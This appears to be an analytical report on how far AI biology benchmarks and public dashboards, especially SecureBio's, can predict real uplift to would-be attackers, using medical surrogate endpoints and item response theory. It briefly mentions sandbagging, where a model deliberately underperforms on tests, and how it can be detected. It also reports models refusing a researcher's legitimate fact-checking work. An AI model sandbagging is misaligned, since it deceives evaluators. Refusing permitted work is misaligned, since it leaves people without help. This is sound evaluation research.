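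Researchers cannot apply these criteria directly to a benchmark. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that a test of an AI system scores the system's outputs, while the outcome concerns people's behaviour, so no single unit has both measurements. But the first criterion has a rough equivalent, which is that two models with the same score would have to give the same people the same help. The length of a model's answers, its willingness to answer and its ability to read a photograph could not affect that help separately from the score.

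Prentice also warned that a proxy works only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a question-and-answer score might be a fair guide to the difference between two chatbots but a poor one to how much more a chatbot can do when it controls a laboratory robot.

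### A drug that improved the proxy and raised deaths

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers took patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, a risk ratio of 2.4. About two-thirds of the deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

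*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox". The drugs reduced the extra beats, and people with fewer extra beats were less likely to die, yet the drugs increased deaths. The drugs evidently also affected survival in some way other than by reducing extra beats, so Prentice's first criterion failed.

The AI equivalent would be a model that scores higher than its predecessor but helps its users less. This could happen if the new model's answers were harder to follow, or if its remaining mistakes were harder for a novice to recognise. The heart trial shows that a plausible mechanism and a real correlation are not enough to validate a proxy, but it is not evidence that biology benchmarks mislead in this way. Trial results can also mislead when people apply them too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises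 doctors for applying the trial's findings to heart conditions it had not studied.

### Why correlation is not enough

Statisticians distinguish two ways a proxy can relate to an outcome. In individual-level surrogacy, patients who do better on the proxy also do better on the true outcome. In trial-level surrogacy, treatments with a larger effect on the proxy also have a larger effect on the true outcome. The usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the true outcome that can be predicted from their effects on the proxy.

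Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and some of them have no cancer left by then. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with no remaining cancer relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But at the trial level, a drug's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer barely predicted its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03). Relapse was a much better proxy for survival in the trials of treatment after surgery (R² = 0.85).

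Such a gap may arise because doctors react to the proxy. Patients with remaining cancer may get stronger treatment after surgery, which can make up for a weaker drug given before it. AI companies react similarly when they add safeguards because of a high benchmark score. The higher-scoring model may then give the public less help than a lower-scoring one, even though it could give more without the safeguards.

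Another reason is that healthier patients tend to do well on both measures, whichever drug they take. Similarly, newer AI models score higher, and their users have had more practice with chatbots. Scores and users' results could therefore rise together even if the models' extra knowledge made no difference.

A good proxy can also become less reliable. In advanced bowel cancer, the R² between drugs' effects on tumour progression and on survival was 0.98 in ten early trials but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that this can happen when patients have more treatments available after their cancer progresses. Benchmarks have another weakness, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* identifies as Goodhart's law. Once people aim for a high score, the score becomes a worse measure of the underlying ability.

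Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a ranking of the evidence for proxies. A plausible mechanism ranks lowest, a correlation among patients ranks higher, and randomised trials in which treatments changed both the proxy and the outcome rank highest. Germany's agency for assessing treatments considers the evidence highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and it rejects the proxy if the lower end is 0.49 or less. The evidence for relapse after breast cancer surgery would not count as highly reliable, because its interval starts at 0.67.

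Medicine often relies on surrogates backed by weaker evidence. In a survey of US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and deaths. Biology benchmarks have a plausible mechanism and some weak correlations to support their use as proxies, but hardly any evidence of the highest rank.

### What it would take to validate a biology benchmark

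Switching from one model to another is the benchmark equivalent of giving a new treatment. Before using scores in place of trials, researchers would need to know that a larger rise in score brings a larger rise in uplift for the users and tasks they care about. Here are invented results for five models, A to E, in percentage points.

| Switch | Rise in score | Rise in uplift: novices, written task | Rise in uplift: novices, laboratory task | Rise in uplift: biologists, laboratory task |
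|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B to C | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| C to D | 15 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| D to E | 20 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| R² with rise in score | – | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Each extra point of score adds about 0.8 points of uplift for novices on the written task, so a developer might reasonably predict the next result from the score. But the score does not predict uplift for novices in the laboratory. The models and scores are the same in both cases, so studying the benchmark alone could not reveal this difference.

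Even the 0.98 is uncertain, because it comes from only four switches. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to nearly 1, and the lower end is well below the German agency's minimum.

Filling in the table would require 18 groups of participants, because each of the three combinations of user and task needs five groups with AI and one without. At 75 people per group, about the size of those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, that makes 1,350 people. Even that would be too few. If about 15% of people succeed, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is larger than most of the rises in uplift in the table. Recruiting on this scale is also hard. Gupta and colleagues had more than 2,000 registrations but ended up with 527 usable red teams.

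Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, studied the same problem for ordinary AI products, where companies want to know whether a change that improves a test score will also improve users' results. In one example, measurement error makes a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know the size of the errors, but they still need a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated a rule for releasing changes based on test scores alone, meant to keep harmful or useless changes to at most 5% of those released. The rule exceeded that limit in 20% of simulations when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400.

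Pooling data from different kinds of cases makes it easier to reach such numbers, but it can create a false relationship. Schultzberg constructed two sets of changes in which the score did not predict the outcome (R² = 0), yet combining them gave an R² of 0.81. Pooling data on chatbots from 2023 with data on agents from 2026 could have the same effect.

Even a precisely measured proxy can predict an outcome poorly. Schultzberg had an AI model rate the clarity of headlines from 183 past experiments, then compared the ratings with readers' clicks. Both measures were fairly reliable, but R² was only 0.023. Clarity may not be what makes people click, just as knowledge of virology may not be what a novice in a laboratory lacks.

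The main biology trials since 2025 supply very little of the necessary data.

| Trial | Models with separate results | Switches to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | None (several models in one AI group) | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | None (participants chose among models) | 0 |
| Gupta and colleagues, planning | One | 0 |
| Anthropic 2025, planning | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 1 |
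| Anthropic 2026, planning | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 2 |
| Reflection 2026, planning | Kimi K3, Beam | 1 |

All four switches come from planning trials with about ten people per model. In Reflection's trial, Beam scored 1.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on the text-only virology questions, but its users' plans scored 6.2 points lower, probably by chance. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, so their trial has little variation in benchmark scores to learn from. Participants also picked which models to use, so comparing results by model would mean comparing different kinds of people.

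Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between tasks. Models' own scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and the human pathogen test were similar, but AI raised novices' scores by 22.6 points on the virology test and 30.9 on the pathogen test. On ABC-Bench's screening task, AI did not raise novices' scores, although the models that answered had outscored the experts. The tests differ in format and difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence about any one of them, but it gives no reason to think that scores alone can predict uplift.

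Even a validated score would stand in only for uplift in a trial. Researchers cannot validate the link between that uplift and real harm in the same way, because there have been too few biological attacks.

### Ruling out risk with a low score

The best case for benchmarks asks less of them. It does not require scores to predict the size of the uplift, only that a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much. The argument has three premises:

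1. A model must be able to answer questions like these to give a novice material help.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model did badly.

If all three are true, the model probably gives novices little help. The argument worked well for early models, which did worse than experts on most biology tests.

The first premise is plausible for troubleshooting, but a model can also help in ways that a test leaves out, such as finding the right paper. People may also get more from using several models than one would expect from each model's score. This may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam.

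The second premise needs evidence about how the developer ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, poor elicitation, or safeguards that the developer did not try hard enough to bypass. A model's useful ability can also grow after testing as people build tools around it.

Models now outscore the experts on most existing tests, so the third premise is false for those tests and the argument no longer applies. A developer also cannot reverse the argument to show that high-scoring models are dangerous. The argument assumes that a model must be able to answer the test questions to help a user, but a model that can answer them may still not help, because other things may prevent its answers from reaching or benefiting the user.

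A high score can be much weaker evidence than a low one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of 100 models give novices material help, and that 29 of those 30 outscore the experts. Of the 70 that give no material help, 35 also outscore them. Only one of the 36 models that don't outscore the experts gives material help, so a low score cuts the estimated chance of material help from 30% to about 3%. Of the 64 that do outscore them, 29 give material help, so a high score raises the chance only to about 45%. If all 100 models outscored the experts, a high score would leave the estimate at 30%.

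Harder tests could again support the argument that a low score rules out material help. Models still do badly at choosing which experiment to run first, for example. But a low score on that skill would rule out material help only if a harmful project required the skill. METR also observes that models seem to beat most new benchmarks within months.

### Adding safeguards as a precaution

A developer who cannot rule out a risk may still decide to act on it. Let p be the probability that a model gives people material help with a weapon, B the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards, with B and C in the same units. The safeguards are worth having if:

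p × B > C

If B is 50 times C, this is true whenever p is above 2%. A developer can therefore think a model is probably harmless and still have good reason to restrict it.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It said it had not determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold for those protections, but that it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic also had evidence besides benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own trials, which found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, contributed to the decision.

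OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent. It applied its safeguards for high biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Recent decisions have not all been precautionary. When Amazon strengthened its safeguards after the radiological result in 2026, it was responding to measured uplift.

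Anthropic's 2025 decision implies that the chance of serious misuse was high enough to justify the protections. It does not imply that Claude Opus 4 would enable a novice to make a weapon, that anyone would try, or that a particular number of people would die. It is a mistake to cite the decision as proof of danger or to dismiss it because it isn't proof.

Precautionary restrictions still need evidence about p, B and C. If being unable to rule out harm were enough to justify a restriction, it would justify every restriction on every strong model, however much the restriction hindered scientists with legitimate questions. Better trials could show which restrictions are worth that burden.

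METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Filters for hazardous questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals.

### Regular trials and fuller reports

Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, proposes in a post for METR that researchers run such trials about twice a year, and more often over time. Each trial would test several models together, and the results would help validate the benchmarks that companies use for models released between trials.

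Righetti argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Companies can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts.

Righetti adds that including another model is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if participants can switch between models, as they did in 2025. But to get a separate result for each model, a study needs another group of participants for every model it adds, plus space and materials for them.

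Two trials a year would also be far too few to validate a benchmark by medical standards. If each trial gave separate results for three models, it would provide data on two switches between models, or four a year. At that rate, collecting data on 100 switches would take 25 years. Regular trials are more useful for checking whether scores have become badly misleading.

If researchers fully test only models with worrying scores, they won't learn whether the low-scoring models were as harmless as they seemed. For ordinary products, Schultzberg proposes fully testing a random sample of the cases whose scores raised no concern.

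*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts, aims to improve how companies report benchmarks. It recommends that they state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would show their conclusions to be wrong, and whether they pre-registered those conditions. It also recommends reporting the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, predictions about near-term performance and any notable disagreement over the results. When details are too dangerous to publish, an independent organisation can examine them and publish a statement.

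The standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could follow it fully while using a benchmark whose scores don't predict uplift. But researchers need the reported information to validate a benchmark, because they cannot match a score to a trial result without knowing whether both came from the same model with the same safeguards.

The main practical objection to relying on trials is that they lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended. By METR's count, companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible and suggests that companies tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That works for a model that a company hosts itself, if the risk in the meantime is tolerable, but not for one that people have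 already downloaded.

Trials may also understate what people can do outside them, because users' skills and the available tools can improve after a trial ends. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. If so, a benchmark that perfectly predicted the results of such trials would also underestimate what those novices could achieve. Researchers could estimate the size of this error by giving a randomly chosen group of participants several weeks of practice with the models before the trial.

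## What public dashboards of biology scores can and cannot establish

Laboratory trials are rare, but new benchmark scores come out with almost every model release, so people who track AI's abilities in biology rely mostly on scores. Several organisations now publish these scores on dashboards.

SecureBio launched the most detailed public dashboard, "Trends in Biology", in June 2026. At launch it covered more than three years of models from nine companies and over a dozen measures, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and ABC-Bench. It also showed how well models refuse hazardous requests. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records a grant of $18,550 for the dashboard in March 2025. SecureBio hoped that public data would make the debate about AI and biological research more rigorous.

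SecureBio runs every model through the same pipeline with identical settings. This avoids a problem with companies' own reports, in which one company may use an easier version of a test than another. The shared settings may not be the best ones for each model, so the scores are better for comparing models than for finding the most any one model can do.

SecureBio highlights that leading models have outscored the human experts and that scores keep rising. Both claims are about scores, and the data support them. Readers are more likely to misread the dashboard's combined figure, the Bio Capabilities Index.

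### How the index combines different tests

SecureBio built the index with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that they are related like this:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

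The result is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker model close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between.

The curve comes from item response theory, which researchers developed for testing people. According to Ai2, an AI research institute, the theory starts from the idea that some questions are harder than others, and some are better at telling strong test-takers from weak ones. It normally estimates these properties for each question. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that Epoch's index treats a whole benchmark as one question. Fitting the curve this way cannot reveal a faulty question or show which questions produced a rise in the score.

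A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the curve fits the known scores as closely as possible. This requires scores from some models on more than one test.

Suppose model A scored 80% on an easy test and model B scored 50% on a hard one. Neither took the other's test, so their scores alone cannot show which is stronger. But a third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. With a slope of 1, those two scores imply that the tests differ in difficulty by 2 units. If the easy test has difficulty 0, model A's ability is 1.4 and model B's is 2.0, so model B ranks higher despite its lower score.

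The main benefit of an index is that it links old tests to the new ones that replace them. Without such links, a chart of progress would have to start again every year or two as tests stopped being useful.

### What a unit of the index is worth

These are the scores that the formula predicts on a test with a slope of 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
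| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

One unit of ability raises the score by 23 points in the middle of the range but by only about 3 points near the ceiling. Scores may therefore level off at 95% even while the model's ability keeps growing at the same pace.

Conversely, small chance differences in score near the ceiling produce large differences in estimated ability. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the estimate by 0.04 units if the model previously scored 50%, but by 0.70 units if it previously scored 98%. An index therefore needs some tests on which the best models still score in the middle of the range.

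The units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' units, the gap between these models was about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

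Percentage comparisons on such an index are therefore meaningless. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, GPT-5 would be 67% above it, with no change in the data. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Differences in points between models are more meaningful, provided the S-shaped curve describes the tests reasonably well.

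Epoch AI says that the steepness of a trend in its index has no meaning by itself, but that a change in steepness shows faster or slower progress. The same should hold for biology. If the Bio Capabilities Index rose by 5 points one year and 10 the next, that would be some evidence that progress had sped up, but it would not show what the extra 5 points allowed anyone to do.

Researchers can give an index practical meaning by comparing it with an outside measure. Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. A model's score on the index predicted the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

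Researchers have too few trials to work out how much uplift a point on the biology index corresponds to, and too few attacks to do the same for casualties. A 10-point rise in the index could come with many more novices succeeding, or no more than before.

### Which questions still separate models

An index shows that scores have risen. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked more specifically what AI can do now that it could not do before. They applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks and combined it with a scheme for interpreting the tasks.

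Many of the tasks, they found, are no longer informative. The reason lies in the S-shaped curve. If p is the chance that a model gets a question right, the information that its answer gives about its ability is:

I = α² × p × (1 − p)

With a slope of 1, a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information. At 95%, it provides about 0.05, so about five such questions are needed to learn as much. A question that the model will almost certainly get wrong is just as uninformative. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting tradeoff for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

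Ellison and colleagues also found a "discriminating frontier", a set of tasks on which models still score differently. Recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks, which they describe as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

Part of that pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit. Its score on easy questions can only rise from 97% to about 99%, while its score on hard questions may rise from 50% to 73%. Once models have nearly mastered the easy tasks, gains will show up mostly on the hard ones. The finding is still useful because it shows that progress didn't stop at the easy tasks.

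This kind of analysis uses models' answers, which can show that a task is hard and that strong models do better on it, but not that doing the task well brings anyone closer to causing harm. That link is theorized, based on experts' reasoning about what a harmful project would require. The reasoning may well be right, but only trials with people could test it.

How well a question separates models is also a poor guide to its importance. An obscure question about the history of virus classification might sort models perfectly and have nothing to do with risk. A basic question that every model now answers cannot show which model is best, but its answer might be just what a novice lacks. Researchers who drop easy questions to save money are selecting for measurement, and the dropped questions may still matter to users.

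### One number for several abilities

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this is "of course not the case" but defend the assumption as the simplest starting point. It works reasonably well for general benchmarks, and the index accounted for about 81% of the variation on those with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images, and Google's Gemini models doing better than predicted on the image test.

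Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall index score despite being very capable in its own field. In biology, a model that was excellent at designing proteins but mediocre at everything else would look unremarkable, even if protein design were the skill to worry about. Ai2's BenchMIRT, a version of item response theory, estimates several abilities separately.

The choice of tests also affects the ranking. Suppose models A and B each take two tests of equal difficulty, both with a slope of 1. On troubleshooting, A scores 73% and B scores 27%. On protein design, the scores are reversed, so the models tie with an estimated ability of 0 each. If the index's designers then add two more troubleshooting tests, on which both models score as they did on the first, A's estimated ability rises to about 0.5 and B's falls to about −0.5. This puts A almost a full unit ahead,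 even though neither model has changed.

Real tests overlap too. SecureBio modelled its molecular biology and human pathogen tests on the VCT, so three of its four question-and-answer tests share a design. They cover different subjects, but a combined score may credit a model three times for being good at this style of question. The score would be easier to interpret if its makers reported how much it changes when they leave out each test in turn.

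Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same kind of problem in tests of safe behaviour. They analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models, and describe such benchmarks as redundant and heavily correlated. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Averaging the eight scores would blur these factors together, so a truthful model that refuses nothing could get the same middling score as an untruthful model that refuses a great deal.

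### Missing and private results

Ho and colleagues' data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Scores are often missing for a reason, since older models may never be tested on the newest benchmarks and a company may publish the results that make its model look good. The index estimates ability from whatever scores exist, which would be sensible if the gaps were accidental. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because estimates for those models would be unreliable. SecureBio runs its own tests, which should leave fewer gaps in its data than in a collection of published scores.

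When almost every model fails a new test, the scores all lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method then tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. The estimate improves as stronger models take the test. Because the method fits all models and tests together, a model's index can change when other models take new tests, even if nobody has retested it. Readers comparing an index value from June with one from December should check that both come from the same fit.

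An index also depends on which score it uses for each model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that Epoch's index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings. The best score is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but it favours models that people have tested more often. If five settings made no real difference and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average. *Frontier Lag* also repeated its analysis with a different capability index, and two of its main results kept the same direction. Dashboards could also check whether a trend holds with a different index.

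SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists World Class Bio, the molecular biology test and the human pathogen test as non-public. Keeping the questions secret stops them from leaking into training data and avoids publishing a list of sensitive topics. But outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound or whether two of the tests cover much the same material. They have to trust SecureBio on both points, though it doesn't sell the models it grades.

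Some of the newest tests never appear on public dashboards. Turner describes an internal OpenAI test called EUREKA-Bench, in which GPT-6.2 had to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI graded each method's accuracy and novelty separately. Tests like this are closer to research than most public tests, and only the company that runs them can say how its older models compare. Public dashboards may therefore be most complete for abilities that models mastered some time ago.

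### Refused questions

A raw score counts refused questions as wrong, while SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" score leaves them out. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions and gets a fraction q of those right, its raw score is a × q and its corrected score is q.

Neither tells what the model would have scored had it answered everything. That score lies somewhere between two limits:

a × q ≤ full score ≤ a × q + (1 − a)

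The lower limit applies if the model would have failed every question it refused, and the upper limit if it would have got them all right.

SecureBio faced this problem in its pre-release tests of GPT-5.5. The model scored 64.7% on the human pathogen test and refused only 0.1% of the questions, so counting the refused questions as right or wrong barely changes its score. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score but refused over 90% of the test. If it refused 90% and got 70% of the rest right, its full score could be anything from 7% to 97%. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts, and anyone who copies the number without the sign leaves out the high refusal rate.

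How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. On World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 has a corrected score of 53.2%. Three older OpenAI models have higher corrected scores, with GPT-5.2 Pro at 63.2%, GPT-5.4 at 57.2% and GPT-5.2 at 56.2%. Each of the three refused about 16% of the questions, and if those refusals count as wrong, their scores drop to about 53%, 48% and 47%. GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%, so its score changes by less than three points. It ranks fourth by corrected score and first or second by raw score.

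Both methods wrongly assume that a refusal contains no help. On ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes refused but then gave a supposedly safer alternative that contained much of the answer. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the raw accuracy was above zero. The corrected score leaves out every run with a refusal, even those that would have given a user something useful. On ABC-Bench's dual-use screening task, GPT-5.5 partly or fully refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

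A dashboard should probably show the raw score, the corrected score and the refusal rate together. An index based only on the raw score mixes what a model knows with what it is willing to say, while one based only on the corrected score rests on the few questions the model answered.

### The tested model and the one people use

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biology filter off, so it could not compare the model's refusals with those of GPT-5.4, which was tested with such a filter on.

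SecureBio uses BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates, to measure the safeguards that public users encounter. Some prompts are hazardous requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users, and the rest are harmless or borderline questions that it should answer. The "refuse" score is the share of hazardous requests that a model refuses, and the "permit" score is the share of the remaining questions that it answers.

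Companies change these safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers. These tests now have their own tab on the dashboard.

| Model | Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous requests refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous requests refused | 88.5% | about 80% |
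| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless questions answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The change in Claude Opus 5.5 happened in the week from 29 October to 5 November 2026, and the model still refused almost every hazardous request. SecureBio attributes the changes to filters around the models, because the number of requests blocked before the models could reply also changed. A safety score from a model's launch may therefore be out of date within weeks, even though its score on a knowledge test with the filters off would not have changed.

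Low permit scores have a downside when the refused work is legitimate. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Turner tried to check the facts in a draft with AI agents, but nearly every model refused some of the work because of its subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

Even a current and accurate safeguard score describes only one product. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that a few leading closed models have the strongest protections, but that these protections offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are free to download. Someone refused by one model can try another. The most capable model with weak safeguards may therefore matter more for estimating what people can get from AI than the average of all models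 on the chart.

Item response theory could help detect such changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that it can reveal when a company has swapped the model behind a service, and can catch simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also found that about ten well-chosen questions can stand in for some full safety benchmarks, which would cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. Dashboard operators could then test models every week.

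### Dashboards that report risk

SecureBio calls its combined figure an index of capabilities. Other dashboards give similar data a stronger label, either the word "risk" or the name of a danger.

TakeOverBench, for example, has shown a VCT score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 under the heading "Biological weapons development". The score means that the model answered 48% of a set of troubleshooting questions correctly. The description of the test below the score is accurate, and the dashboard's makers chose the VCT partly because major AI companies share it. But a reader who sees the heading and the number together may conclude that AI is about halfway to a weapon.

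Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers and combines capability and safety scores in a "Risk Index". *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the index for biological risks rose 38% in a year. The index improves on capability scores alone because it accounts for safeguards. The platform rates the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk, although they include some of the most capable models.

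The 38% is still not an increase in the probability of harm. It refers to the highest value any model has reached so far, which can never fall. One careless release would push it up permanently, even if every other company improved its safeguards. Neither part of the index includes information about how many people attempt harm or how far they get.

Safety scores also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Concordia AI used two benchmarks of harmful biology requests. On one, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, but only 15% did on the other. An index built on the first would make the same models look considerably safer than one built on the second.

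RAND is developing a different kind of public rating, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which covers specialised AI tools such as those that design proteins. It builds on an earlier index in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 tools, rating 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (to be assessed case by case). RAND will consider how accessible a tool is as well as what it can do, and will share its detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Colours suit this kind of rating better than a percentage would, because they show officials which tools to look at first without suggesting a measured probability.

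### Which claims the scores support

The safest claims to draw from a dashboard are comparisons between models on the same test, but even then a small lead may not hold on similar questions. Suppose one model scores 52% on the 322 questions of the VCT and another scores 50%, and that on a fifth of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the 2-point difference is then about 2.5 points, so the order could easily reverse on a fresh set of questions.

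Companies also use such comparisons to judge risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative capability assessments", in which developers infer a new model's relative risk by comparing it with earlier models. For example, if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that is already public with similar safeguards, it probably adds little risk, but a higher score would not show that it adds much.

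SecureBio intends the dashboard to show when benchmarks become saturated, and a cluster of scores near 100% is a good sign of saturation. A plateau at 85% is harder to interpret, because the remaining questions might be faulty, very difficult, or ones the models refuse to answer.

The table applies these points to six claims someone might make after seeing a dashboard. "With further evidence" means the scores are relevant but cannot establish the claim on their own.

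| Claim | Do the scores support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model A outscores model B on this test | Yes | A standard pipeline makes the comparison fair, if the refusal rates are similar. A claim about biology in general needs a lead larger than the margin of error and several different tests. |
| AI models are getting better at biology tests | Yes | Scores have risen for more than three years on many tests, some with private questions that are unlikely to have leaked. |
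| This test is exhausted | With further evidence | Scores must be close to the highest that is possible. Finding that limit requires results for individual questions, including any that are faulty. |
| Model A has stronger safeguards than model B | With further evidence | Recent tests of both public products can show it for those prompts. Scores from a model's launch, or with filters off, cannot. |
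| Novices are now more capable because of AI | With further evidence | A dashboard has no human users. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain on written questions with 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better laboratory advice, but nobody has published a trial of whether novices succeed more often with it. |
| The risk of a biological attack has doubled | No | Index units have no natural zero, so a doubled index has no meaning. The scores also contain nothing about the number of attempts, their chance of success or the harm from a success. |
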